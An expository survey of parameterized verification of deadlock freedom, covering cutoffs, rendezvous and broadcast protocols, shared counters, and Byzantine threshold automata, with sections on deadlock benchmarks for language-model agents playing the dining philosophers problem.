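Some methods try to prove deadlock freedom without first finding a cutoff. *Global and Local Deadlock Freedom in BIP*, by Attie, Bensalem and colleagues, checks a condition on small parts of a single large system of fixed size. If the condition holds, the whole system is free of deadlocks. If it fails, the method tries again with larger parts.

*Parameterized Verification of Deterministic MPI Programs* (Siegel, 2026) covers programs with any number of processes. MPI, the Message Passing Interface, is a standard library for parallel scientific programs, which may run as thousands of processes. Siegel writes that checking a program with only a few processes leaves many practitioners unconvinced, partly because defects often appear only at large and seemingly random process counts.

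In Siegel's main example, n processes form a ring and each holds a number. In each round, every process sends its current number to the left, receives a new one from the right and adds it to a running total. After n − 1 rounds, every process has the sum of all the original numbers.

To prove that this program cannot deadlock, the user assigns a level to every send and receive. If we count rounds from 0, the send in round j has level 2j + 1 and the receive has level 2j + 2. The levels must meet two conditions:

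- Within each process, every send or receive has a higher level than the one before it.
- Every receive has a higher level than the send that supplies its message.

Suppose that sending never blocks and that some processes are waiting for messages that never arrive. Take the waiting receive with the lowest level. Its message has not been sent. A separate check ensures that each process sends as many messages as the others expect, so the sender cannot have finished and must be waiting at an earlier receive. That receive has a lower level than the missing send, which has a lower level than the first receive. This contradicts our choice of the lowest one.

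If every process tried to receive before sending, they would all wait forever. No levels could meet the conditions in that case, because each receive would need a lower level than the send after it, and that send would need a lower level than the receive in the next process. Applied around the whole ring, these requirements would force a level to be lower than itself.

The user also states how many messages each process sends to every other process and what is true of the messages' contents. A tool then turns the parallel program into a sequential one that represents any single process in a group of any size. Theorem provers check the conditions for all group sizes at once. Unlike the templates in most of the earlier theorems, these processes can store numbers and arrays without a fixed limit, and they can use their own position and the total number of processes.

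The result also depends on whether the MPI implementation stores a message or makes the sender wait until the receiver is ready, since MPI allows both. If senders have to wait, the example deadlocks because every process sends first. The program could therefore pass a test on a system that stores messages and still hang on one that makes senders wait. Siegel avoids this with an MPI operation that sends and receives at the same time.

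With this method, Siegel proved that five C programs never deadlock, always terminate and compute the right result for any number of processes, up to the limits of C's number types. Every receive must name the process it expects a message from, so the method does not cover agents that respond to whichever message arrives first. The user must also find suitable levels and other annotations. If the provers fail, the program may be faulty, or the annotations may be wrong or too weak.

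## Agents that meet in pairs, and whether any sufficient size exists

Siegel's method requires every receive to name its sender, but in many systems agents interact with whichever partner they meet. In 1992, German and Sistla introduced a model of such systems, now called rendezvous systems. All agents run the same finite template, and when two meet, both can change state simultaneously. The doubling template was one example. In *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, Horn and Sangnier (2020) suggest that the model could also be used for crowds and biological systems.

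Horn and Sangnier asked whether there is a size at and above which every group can bring all its agents to a final state. An algorithm can answer this quickly if the agents are all alike. If one agent has its own template, the question is still decidable, but no computer could solve the worst cases.

### Counting agents as tokens

If we count the agents in each state, as in counter abstraction, we can represent the system as a Petri net, which consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. Each state of the template becomes a place, and each agent becomes a token in the place for its current state. Each kind of meeting becomes a transition that removes two tokens and puts two back, possibly in other places. A transition can occur only if the tokens it removes are present.

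Horn and Sangnier cover all sizes with a single net by adding a transition that creates tokens in the initial place. The net keeps exact counts, so unlike coarse counter abstraction, it has no spurious behaviour. However, its tokens can be arranged in infinitely many ways, so a model checker cannot visit every arrangement.

How hard such a net is to analyse depends heavily on the question, as Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020) point out in *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy*. Checking whether some group can put at least one agent in a given state takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most a fixed power of the template's length. Checking whether some group can put exactly one agent there is as hard as the reachability problem for Petri nets, which asks whether a net can get from one exact arrangement of tokens to another. Roupin (2026),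 in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, lists that problem as Ackermann-complete, so its worst cases grow as enormously as those for trees of agents with limited depth.

### When every large enough group can finish

Suppose all agents start out waiting, and the only rule is that when two waiting agents meet, both finish. An even number of agents can all finish, but an odd number always leaves one waiting. This deadlock disappears when we add an agent and comes back when we add another, so success at one size never guarantees success at every larger size.

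Suppose a second rule lets a waiting agent finish when it meets a finished one. A group of three can then finish, because the last agent can meet either of the others. The same works for larger groups, so every group of two or more can finish, but a lone agent cannot.

Horn and Sangnier call a number B a cutoff if every group of at least B agents can bring all its agents to the final state. This is stricter than the first meaning of the word, under which one failing size is enough to answer the question. A number that meets the stricter definition is a sufficient size, and some templates have none.

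A group "can finish" if at least one sequence of events leads to it finishing. If we add a third rule that lets two waiting agents give up permanently, every group of two or more can still finish, but it may also fail.

A group counts as able to finish if at least one possible run succeeds, so two groups of identical agents that can each finish can also do so side by side, as one larger group. Horn and Sangnier use this to show that if groups of N and N + 1 can finish, so can every group of N² or more. For example, if groups of three and four can finish, nine agents can split into 3 + 3 + 3, ten into 3 + 3 + 4, and eleven into 3 + 4 + 4. Adding more threes gives every larger number. In this example, six is already a sufficient size, since 6 = 3 + 3, 7 = 3 + 4 and 8 = 4 + 4.

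### A test that splits agents into fractions

We could look for two such neighbouring sizes by trying one size after another, but the search would never end if there were none. Balasubramanian and colleagues found an algorithm that always answers in polynomial time when all agents are alike. It treats agents as if they were divisible and applies two tests:

1. **Fractions.** Can the rules, applied in fractional amounts and in a possible order, turn one unit of waiting agents into one unit of finished agents? If so, find all the rules that such a run can use.
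2. **Whole numbers.** Can we assign a whole number to each of those rules, negative numbers included, so that their combined effect is to turn exactly one waiting agent into a finished one?

A sufficient size exists exactly when both answers are yes.

The first rule alone passes the first test, because half an application turns one waiting agent into one finished agent. It fails the second test because each application affects two agents, so no whole number of applications affects just one.

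With both rules, we can apply the first rule 0.25 times, which leaves half a unit waiting and half a unit finished. We then apply the second rule 0.5 times to finish the rest. For the second test, we apply the first rule zero times and the second rule once. Both tests succeed, so a sufficient size exists.

The fractions show that some large group can finish, because we can multiply all the amounts until they are whole numbers and no rule runs short of agents. The whole numbers then show how to handle one more agent. A large group applies each rule many times, so it can apply some slightly more often and others slightly less often. Two neighbouring sizes therefore both succeed.

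The smallest sufficient size can be very large. Horn and Sangnier describe a template with a chain of states. Getting one agent into the first state takes two agents, getting one into the second and leaving the first empty takes four, and the number doubles with each further state. With a chain of 20 states, a group of fewer than a million agents can never finish. Testing every group of up to 1,000 agents would show only failures, although every large enough group can succeed. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient size, if there is one, is at most exponential in a power of the template's length. Their algorithm can determine whether it exists without simulating a group that large.

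If no sufficient size exists, leaving a few agents behind may still be acceptable. Under the first rule, no more than one agent ever has to be stranded, however large the group. But if one agent finished and the other gave up whenever two waiting agents met, at least half the group would fail. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that an algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether some fixed number of stranded agents is enough for groups of every size.

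### What a leader changes

A leader is one extra agent that has its own template and must also reach a final state. Two successful groups may no longer form a successful larger group when combined, because there is only one leader. For example, if the leader can let either three or four agents finish, one by one, and then stops, only groups of three or four succeed.

A leader can also direct the other agents to imitate any Petri net. In Horn and Sangnier's construction, it does this as follows:

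1. The leader moves some agents from the initial state into a reserve.
2. To add a token to a place, it moves an agent from the reserve to the matching state.
3. To remove a token, it moves an agent from that state to the final state.
4. It sends any agents it doesn't need straight from the initial state to the final state.

The leader and all the agents can finish only if the net can reach exactly the target arrangement. Spare agents do not prevent this, so if the system can finish at one size, it can finish at every larger size. An algorithm that decides whether a sufficient size exists therefore also solves the reachability problem for Petri nets.

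The question becomes easier again if meetings are symmetric, meaning that either partner can take either role. Two agents can then go through any sequence of states together by meeting each other at every step. So if one group of even size and one of odd size can finish, every group at least as large as both can too, even with a leader. Both rules in the waiting example are symmetric.

| System | Horn and Sangnier | Balasubramanian and colleagues |
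|---|---|---|
| No leader | EXPSPACE | P-complete |
| No leader, symmetric | NP | NC |
| Leader, symmetric | PSPACE | NP-complete |
| Leader | decidable, non-elementary | decidable, non-elementary |

In practice, P means the method should handle fairly large templates, and NC means many processors in parallel can speed it up greatly. For NP-complete problems, all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. PSPACE allows polynomial memory but possibly exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. "Non-elementary" means no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. All of these terms describe difficulty on the hardest templates.

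### Messages that reach every agent

In a broadcast protocol, one agent sends a message and all the others react at once, each according to its state. Esparza, Finkel and Mayr (1999) showed that safety properties of such systems are decidable but liveness properties are not, as reported in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024).

The method for safety is a backward search, like the one Felli and colleagues used for robots and a cannon, but here it always halts. Suppose agents share a file and are idle, reading or writing. When an idle agent starts to read, its message turns every writer into a reader. When an idle agent starts to write, its message should make all readers and writers idle, but the designer has forgotten the readers, so they carry on. The unwanted states are those with at least one reader and at least one writer. The search goes as follows:

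1. It starts with "at least one reader and one writer".
2. The last move must have been an idle agent starting to write while another was reading. This gives "at least one idle agent and one reader".
3. One move earlier, an idle agent could have started to read while another was idle. This gives "at least two idle agents". Other ways to reach step 2 also need an idle agent and a reader, so step 2 already covers them.

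All agents start idle, so the error can occur in every group of two or more. If readers obey the message, no move leads to an unwanted state. The search then stops at once, which proves the property for every size.

Each line of this search sets minimum numbers of agents, so it describes infinitely many groups. This works because adding agents never makes a move impossible. Extra agents react to a broadcast but can't prevent it. With conjunctive guards, however, an extra agent that is writing can block another from starting. Computer scientists call a system well-structured if larger arrangements can always match the moves of smaller ones and the ordering has the property that makes the search halt.

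*The Power of Well-Structured Systems* (Schmitz and Schnoebelen, 2014) explains why the backward search must end. Each arrangement can be written as a list of numbers that gives how many agents are in each state. One list covers another if none of its numbers is smaller than the matching number in the other. In any infinite sequence of lists, some later list covers an earlier one. This is because the sequence has an infinite subsequence in which the first number never falls, which in turn has one in which the second number never falls, and so on for every state. In the final subsequence no number falls, so each list covers the ones before it. The backward search keeps a new list only if it covers none of the earlier ones, so it can keep only finitely many.

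It can still take a very long time. After (3, 5), the next list could be (2, 1000), because only one number has to be smaller. Schmitz and Schnoebelen give an example in which agents can also create new ones. Using up one agent in state q doubles the number in state c. Using up one in state r moves all the agents in c to q and leaves a single new one in c. From one agent in c, one in q and three in r, the system can reach 65,536 agents in c. With a fourth agent in r, it can reach 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Every run ends, but there seems to be no useful limit on how long it can take.

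For liveness, broadcasts let the agents imitate a two-counter machine. One agent broadcasts a message that makes it the leader and sends all the others to a reserve. The leader then stores each counter as the number of agents in a certain state. To test a counter for zero, it broadcasts a message that permanently removes any agents still in that state. Each false "zero" therefore removes at least one agent, so a group of fixed size can make only finitely many such mistakes. If the leader restarts the machine whenever it halts, infinitely many restarts are possible at some size exactly when the machine really halts. No algorithm can therefore decide whether the restarts always end. The same method doesn't work for safety, because a single false "zero" could lead to the error state.

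Liveness can become decidable when moves are random. *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (2025) shows this for broadcast protocols and for population protocols, in which agents meet in pairs. The result covers whether something good happens with probability 1, and it requires that adding agents to a good state always gives another good state.

The backward search doesn't work for deadlocks, because adding an agent to a deadlocked group may let one of the agents move. Jacobs, Sakr and Völp (2021), in *Automatic Repair and Deadlock Detection for Parameterized Systems*, needed to detect deadlocks because their program repairs unsafe templates by removing moves, and the easiest way to make a system safe is often to stop it altogether. They proved that no algorithm can always detect deadlocks in broadcast protocols. An exact method exists for agents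 that meet in pairs, but they call its complexity prohibitive and discuss approximate methods instead.

### Counters that all agents share

Agents can also interact through shared counters without meeting. In Roupin's model, all counters start at 0, and any agent can add one to a counter, subtract one if the counter is above 0, or test whether it is 0. Roupin asks whether some number of agents allows one agent, or all of them, to reach a final state. This is a weaker requirement than having a sufficient size, because the agents need to succeed at only one size.

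Both questions are undecidable in general. A single agent with two counters can run any program for a two-counter machine, but in a group the other agents may interfere, and no agent starts out as the leader. Roupin's proof therefore makes all the participating agents carry out each step of the program together. If n agents take part, each of the program's counters holds n times its proper value, so it is 0 exactly when its proper value is 0. Extra counters keep the agents synchronized.

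Without tests for zero, both questions take only polynomial time. Suppose each agent does one of three jobs: put a part on a shelf, take two parts and put an assembled unit on a second shelf, or take three units and finish. To check whether some agent can finish, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Any agent can add a part without needing anything first. With enough agents, parts never run out, so the algorithm ignores that counter from now on.
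2. Agents can now add units freely, so it ignores that counter too.
3. Nothing now prevents an agent from finishing, so the answer is yes.

The smallest group that succeeds has ten agents: six to supply parts, three to assemble units and one to finish. The algorithm never needs to compute this minimum. The same kind of question is EXPSPACE-complete for a single agent, so allowing any number of agents makes it much easier.

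Such counters behave like semaphores, a standard tool in concurrent programming that makes a program wait while a counter is 0. Roupin notes that the starting value is crucial. If a counter starts at 1, the first agent to subtract 1 from it differs from the rest and can act as a leader, which makes the problem harder. A semaphore that admits one train at a time to a tunnel starts at 1, so the fast method doesn't cover it.

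With a single counter, both questions remain solvable in polynomial time even if agents can test for zero. Roupin's undecidability proof uses more counters for longer programs, and it is still unknown whether some fixed number of counters is enough to make the questions undecidable.

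## Language-model agents that compete for shared resources

The theorems so far concern agents whose templates list every possible move. A designer can list the actions a language-model agent may choose, but the agent's choice depends on the prompt and partly on chance. A model checker can show whether those actions allow a deadlock. Experiments measure how often agents deadlock, and that rate can change sharply with the number of agents.

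The main experiments use the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a circular table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and keep it, nobody can eat.

### How DPBench sets up the table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to language models in *DPBench*, a benchmark they published in February and extended in June. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and whether its two forks are free. An agent that gets both forks eats for one step and then puts them back automatically.

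In simultaneous play, all agents choose at the same time. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. In sequential play, agents act one at a time, and each sees the results of earlier moves. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and each condition has 20 or 30 episodes.

An episode ends in deadlock as soon as every agent holds exactly one fork. This is not quite a global deadlock in the sense used so far, because the agents could still release their forks, but DPBench assumes that none of them will.

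The extended version also counts time-outs towards the deadlock rate, but its rule for them does not fit all the results. In sequential play, five agents that chose at random ate 0.048 meals per step between them, or about 1.4 meals in 30 steps. On average, at least three of them ate nothing, yet none of the 30 episodes counted as a deadlock. The deadlock rates for sequential play therefore call for more caution.

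### Deadlock rates with five agents

The table gives the share of episodes that ended in deadlock, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Five agents | Simultaneous play | Sequential play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
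| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random choice | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

In simultaneous play, every model except GPT-5.2 deadlocked clearly more often than agents that chose at random. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to "convergent reasoning". In one run, three GPT-5.2 agents each tried to prevent deadlock by following a consistent order, but each took its right fork first, which causes deadlock when all the agents do it.

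Claude and Grok also deadlocked in sequential play, where agents can react to each other. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a tendency to wait by default, and suggest that a prompt discouraging waiting would probably help.

### Ten agents deadlock less often than five

The extended version also tested ten agents in simultaneous play, using two of the models and random choice:

| | Five agents | Ten agents |
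|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 16.7% (7.3–33.6) |
| Random choice | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

The February version reported a similar drop for GPT-5.2, from 95% with three agents to 25% with five. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that a deadlock requires every agent to reach in the same direction, and that in a larger group it is more likely that at least one will act differently.

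This explanation predicts a drop, but perhaps a smaller one. If agents choose independently, the probability that ten all take their left fork is the square of the probability that five do. With one opportunity to deadlock per episode, Gemini's deadlock rate would fall only from 90% to 81%. With ten opportunities, each equally likely to produce deadlock, it would fall to about 35%, and with 30 it would fall to about 15%, close to the observed 10%. But 30 opportunities would mean one at every step, which is unlikely because agents spend some steps eating or waiting for a second fork.

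The prompt may also contribute, because each agent's prompt states how many philosophers are at the table, and a model might choose differently when that number is ten. The data cover only two models and two table sizes, so they cannot separate these explanations or show what would happen with 20 agents.

The 0% deadlock rate for random play also depends on the 30-step limit. If random agents give every action some chance at every step, then from any position they may all put down their forks and then all reach left. With ten agents, this is extremely unlikely in any given few steps, but the chance never falls to zero, so a deadlock would eventually occur with probability 1 if play continued without limit.

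### Newer models, with up to fifteen agents

All the models in those runs now have successors. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, with five, ten and fifteen agents and 30 episodes for each combination. The set-up differs from DPBench. Each agent gets one turn per round, in random order, and an episode has only five rounds. Eating is a separate action, so a meal takes at least three turns.

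With five agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53.3%. These rates do not show whether the models have improved since DPBench, because the rules and prompts also changed.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari give no deadlock rates for the larger groups, but limits on those rates can be calculated from the average scores they report. An episode without deadlock earns 1 point. Meals can add at most 0.1, since no agent has time to eat twice, and unequal meals and idle turns lower the score. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.965 with fifteen agents, so at most about 14% of its episodes ended in deadlock. Its deadlock rate therefore fell steeply between five and fifteen agents. Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, deadlocked in 86.7% of episodes with five agents. With fifteen, it averaged 0.320, so at least half of its episodes still ended in deadlock.

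### What an exhaustive check at five would establish

Under DPBench's default rules, any group of two or more agents can reach the state in which every agent holds its left fork. In simultaneous play, all agents can take their left forks at the first step, because no two share a left fork. In sequential play, they can take them one after another. An exhaustive check with five agents would find this state and support the correct prediction that ten agents can also reach it.

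That prediction rests on the simple argument about left forks, since model-checking only five agents would not by itself prove anything about ten. The cutoffs for deadlocks in guarded protocols don't apply here either, because a philosopher's moves depend on two neighbours rather than on the whole group.

The deadlock rate doesn't carry over between group sizes in the same way. With Gemini agents, it was 90% in groups of five but 10% in groups of ten. Concluding from tests of a large group that the system can't deadlock is a more dangerous mistake. Thirty runs of random play with ten agents produced no deadlock, although deadlock is possible at that size and more common in smaller groups.

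*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that when the agents are language models, specifications that assume deterministic processes should be read as statements about average behavior. This reading suits questions about meals per hour or typical delays. The usual reading is still useful for safety properties, because a model checker can follow every action the language model could take, and the resulting proof holds whatever the probabilities of those actions.

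### A rule that prevents deadlock at every size

One of DPBench's prompts gives the agents, numbered from 0, a protocol for picking up forks. Even-numbered agents take their right fork first, and odd-numbered agents take their left fork first. An agent waits for its first fork if that fork isn't free, and reaches for the second only once it has the first.

We can prove that this rule excludes circular waiting at every size from two up. Number the agents so that each one's right fork is the next one's left fork, and suppose that every agent holds exactly one fork:

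1. If some agent holds its right fork, the next agent cannot hold its left, because that is the same fork. The next agent must therefore hold its right fork too.
2. The same applies to the agent after that, and so on around the table. So either all agents hold their right forks or all hold their left.
3. Under the rule, an agent with only one fork has its first one. Agent 0 would therefore hold its right fork and agent 1 its left, so they can't all hold the same side.

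The circular state is therefore impossible, whether the number of agents is odd or even.

The rule also prevents every other kind of standstill, provided that agents always take a fork they need when it is free. Suppose nobody can move, and some agent A holds no fork. The neighbour on one side must have A's first fork. That neighbour must be waiting for the fork on its far side, because if it had both forks it would eat and put them down. The next agent along must have that fork and be waiting for the one beyond it, and so on around the table. The last agent in this chain is waiting for a fork that A would have to be holding, but A holds none. So everyone must hold exactly one fork, which the first proof rules out.

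Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested this prompt with five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and saw no deadlock in 20 episodes. That result is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16.1% at five agents, and it doesn't cover other sizes. The proof rules out deadlock at every size, but only for agents that follow the rule.

### Obedient agents can still go hungry

The results of those 20 episodes suggest that the agents followed the rule exactly. If they do, an episode under DPBench's rules for simultaneous play is deterministic, and we can work it out by hand. Agents 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, as do agents 2 and 3 for theirs. The lower-numbered agent gets the fork each time, so agents 1 and 3 never eat. Agent 2 eats every three steps, or 10 times in 30 steps. Agents 0 and 4 need the same fork and take turns with it, so each eats 6 times.

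This makes 22 meals, or 0.733 per step. DPBench reports the same average, with no variation between episodes. The calculated meals also give the same fairness score that DPBench reports, 0.409, where 1 means that everyone eats equally often.

The starvation is permanent and occurs at every size. An odd-numbered agent and the even-numbered agent just before it have the same first fork. Whenever that fork is free, the even-numbered agent has no forks and reaches for it, and it wins the tie because its number is lower. With ten obedient agents, all five odd-numbered ones would therefore starve for the whole run. The group would never deadlock, so it would get a perfect score on a benchmark that recorded only deadlocks. A fairer way to settle ties would prevent the starvation without affecting the proof about deadlocks.

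The proof does not cover agents that ignore the prompt. In a circular deadlock, either every agent holds its right fork, which requires all the odd-numbered agents to break the rule and take the wrong fork first, or every agent holds its left fork, which requires all the even-numbered agents to do so. A deadlock therefore needs at least two disobedient agents out of five, or five out of ten, but only one out of three. An agent that takes a fork and then waits forever can still block a neighbour in a system of any size.

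The proof also permits all agents to wait from the start, in which case no deadlock occurs and nobody eats. Something similar happened in the later runs. The software could not read any output from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as an action, so its agents never deadlocked, never ate, and got a perfect average score of 1.0. Mistral-Small 24B agents deadlocked in only 16.7% of five-agent episodes but also ate no meals. They chose the idle action in only about 6% of their attempts, so they were mostly trying to act but making no progress, much as in a livelock.

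### Other prompts, and rounds of messages

DPBench tested several other changes on five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in simultaneous play:

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| Prompt gives the rules but no goal | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
| Prompt asks agents to predict their neighbours' moves | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Prompt asks agents to wait a turn or two at times | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 |
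| Prompt gives the odd-even rule | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |

A single round of messages made little difference for Gemini. The deadlock rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3% with Llama 4 Maverick, though the intervals overlap, and from 25% to 65% with GPT-5.2. In the February version, each message reached the neighbours one step late, after the sender had acted. Agents also did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time.

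With three rounds, the agents exchange plans before anyone moves, and each can respond to what its neighbours have just written. This almost certainly explains much of the improvement, although the evidence comes from only one model. Memory helped much less. Agents deadlocked in 85% of episodes when they could see their last three steps, and in 90% when they could see their last five.

The table shows a 0% deadlock rate for both waiting and the odd-even rule, but only the odd-even rule has been proven to prevent deadlock. Agents that sometimes wait may still all reach left at the same moment, so a model checker would report a possible deadlock at every size. It would report the same for the prompt about neighbours' moves and for the message rounds. For these three methods, the results with five agents put no limit on the deadlock rate with ten or a hundred.

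### Tools that check how agents share data

Deployed language-model agents compete for files, databases and tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. It finds no approach that is sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what the user meant and keeping the agents useful. It gives the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

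Their survey defines a plan as a single sequence of actions, but faults in shared data depend on how several sequences interleave. If one agent reads a file and spends a minute composing a change, another may edit the file before the first writes its change, which will then be based on an old version. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, calls this stale generation and formalises it along with three related faults. Machine-checked proofs show that Khan's detectors are sound and complete for these definitions. The guarantee assumes that a model's output can be replayed exactly, which some software enforces by recording the output.

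Locks prevent such conflicts but can cause long delays. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that under two-phase locking, a standard database method, an agent would have to hold its locks for its entire task, blocking every other agent that needs the same data. Existing systems therefore often run one agent at a time, give each agent its own part of the data, or let each work on a copy and merge the copies afterwards. *CoAgent* instead proposes using the models' understanding of the task to resolve conflicts.

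In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a coordination protocol, and a model checker exhaustively searches it for deadlocks and other faults. The language model then uses any faulty run the checker finds to repair the protocol. All 48 tasks in the benchmark passed after at most four repairs. Twenty of the 29 failed attempts involved deadlocks.

Three of those tasks were versions of the dining philosophers. With seven agents, the model checker examined 867,000 states and found no fault in the language model's first protocol. Xia and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the number of agents in the model, but here a short argument extends it to any number. The protocol has agents take forks in a fixed order, and we can number the forks so that each agent takes its lower-numbered one first. If all the agents were stuck, the one holding the highest-numbered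 fork in use would need a fork with a still higher number. That fork must be free, so the agent could take it. The argument also works when agents share locks in a pattern other than a ring.

The agents must then follow the protocol they receive. Xia and colleagues put each agent's part into its prompt and added a monitor that rejects messages and lock requests outside the design. With GPT-5 mini, 8.8% of runs still ended in deadlock or livelock, because the monitor does not check the order of an agent's steps. Without the full monitor, the rate was 21.1%. A stricter version, in which a mediator handled every lock and message, reduced the rate to 4.5%, but only 44.7% of its runs achieved every objective, compared with 81.5% with the monitor. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt, and the agents could not work around it.

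## Language-model agents that vote on a common value

Agents that vote need to end up with the same answer, even if some of them are faulty, whereas agents that share forks or files mainly need to avoid interfering with one another. In most voting protocols, an agent acts once it has heard from a certain fraction of the group, so its rule changes with the group's size. The earlier theorems assume a template that stays the same at every size, so they don't cover these protocols.

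Other methods can verify voting protocols for every size at once. Groups of language models that improvise instead of following a protocol often fail to agree, even when none of them is faulty.

### Why fewer than a third of the agents may be faulty

A Byzantine agent may misbehave in any way, such as staying silent, lying, or sending different messages to different agents. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that the other agents can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of all the agents are Byzantine.

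A protocol called reliable broadcast shows where the number three comes from. Konnov, Lazić and colleagues (2016), in *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification*, use it as their main example. There are n agents, of which at most t are Byzantine, and the correct agents follow three rules:

1. An agent that receives the original message sends an "echo" to everyone.
2. An agent that has received echoes from t + 1 different agents sends an echo too, if it has not already done so.
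3. An agent that has received echoes from n − t different agents accepts the message.

With 100 agents and t = 33, these thresholds are 34 and 67. An agent that waited for more than 67 echoes might wait forever, because the other 33 agents may be Byzantine and stay silent. Any 34 echoes include at least one from a correct agent, so the Byzantine agents can't start the process by themselves.

Suppose one correct agent accepts the message. Of the 67 echoes it received, at least 34 came from correct agents, which send their echoes to everyone. Every correct agent therefore gets at least 34 echoes and sends its own. There are at least 67 correct agents, so every correct agent gets at least 67 echoes and accepts. In general, n − t echoes include at least n − 2t from correct agents, and the argument works if n − 2t ≥ t + 1, that is, if n ≥ 3t + 1.

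With 99 agents and t = 33, an agent accepts after 66 echoes, but as few as 33 of these may come from correct agents. The other correct agents may receive only those 33, one too few, and wait forever.

Tests with a few agents can easily miss a wrong threshold. Suppose t is the largest whole number below a third of n, and a programmer lets agents accept as soon as more than half the group has echoed. The argument holds only if agents wait for at least 2t + 1 echoes. With four, five or six agents, t is 1 and a majority is at least three, so the protocol works. With seven agents, t is 2 and a majority is four, one fewer than required. If two correct agents echo and the two Byzantine agents send echoes to only one of them, that agent accepts. No other correct agent ever does, because the three that have not echoed receive only two echoes and need three to join in. The protocol works again with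 8, 9 and 12 agents, but it fails with 10, 11 and every number from 13 up.

### Leaving the group size as an unknown

A threshold automaton is a template whose conditions can refer to the size of the group and the number of faulty agents. In the automaton for reliable broadcast, a correct agent is in one of four states: it has not received the message, has received but not echoed it, has echoed it, or has accepted it. As in counter abstraction, the model records only how many agents are in each state.

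The model also tracks x, the number of correct agents that have echoed. It represents the f Byzantine agents only by their possible effect, which is to add at most f echoes, so the condition "t + 1 echoes received" becomes x + f ≥ t + 1. The numbers n, t and f remain unknowns that must satisfy n > 3t and t ≥ f ≥ 0.

This lets a program check exactly how many faults the protocol can withstand. In one of Konnov and colleagues' examples, four agents run the protocol with t = 1, but two of them are Byzantine. Those two send echoes of a message that nobody sent, which is enough to make a correct agent echo it as well. That agent now has three echoes and accepts the message.

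There are infinitely many combinations of n, t and f, and larger groups have longer runs. Konnov and colleagues nevertheless prove that if a protocol can violate a property, it has a violation whose length depends only on the template and the property. To shorten a run, they use three facts:

1. An agent cannot take back an echo, so x never falls and crosses each threshold at most once. Two thresholds therefore divide a run into at most three stretches.
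2. Within a stretch, the available moves stay the same. The order of moves by different agents can change without affecting where the stretch ends.
3. After this reordering, identical moves are next to each other and can count as one step, such as "40 agents echo".

To check whether a state is reachable, each stretch needs at most two such steps for each move in the template. The broadcast template has five moves that change an agent's state, so each stretch needs at most 10 steps. Three stretches, plus the two steps that cross the thresholds, make at most 32 steps in total, regardless of how many agents the group has.

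Liveness properties take more work, because a violation is an infinite run and rearranging its moves could disturb a condition that must hold throughout. Such a run can be reduced to a finite beginning followed by a loop. No agent sends an echo inside the loop, since x would then rise and the loop could not return to its starting point. When the condition is that a chosen group of states stays occupied or stays empty, Konnov and colleagues show that six steps per move are enough for each stretch. To check that at least one correct agent eventually accepts a message that all correct agents have received, they need to examine only three patterns of threshold crossings and loops.

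An SMT solver, which Felli and colleagues also used for the robots and the cannon, checks each pattern. It looks for whole numbers that turn the pattern into a violation. These include n, t, f and the number of agents that take part in each step. If no such numbers exist for any pattern, the protocol is correct at every permitted size. Otherwise, the solver returns a group size and a run that contains the violation. The method needs no cutoff because it limits the length of a violation but not the number of agents.

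The proof covers only agents that send no messages from inside a loop of their template, and only certain combinations of "always" and "eventually". Konnov and colleagues found that ten well-known protocols fit these limits. Their tool, ByMC, verified safety and liveness for all ten in less than a day. For two protocols that try to reach agreement in a single round of messages, it also reported liveness failures in exactly the cases where earlier research had predicted them.

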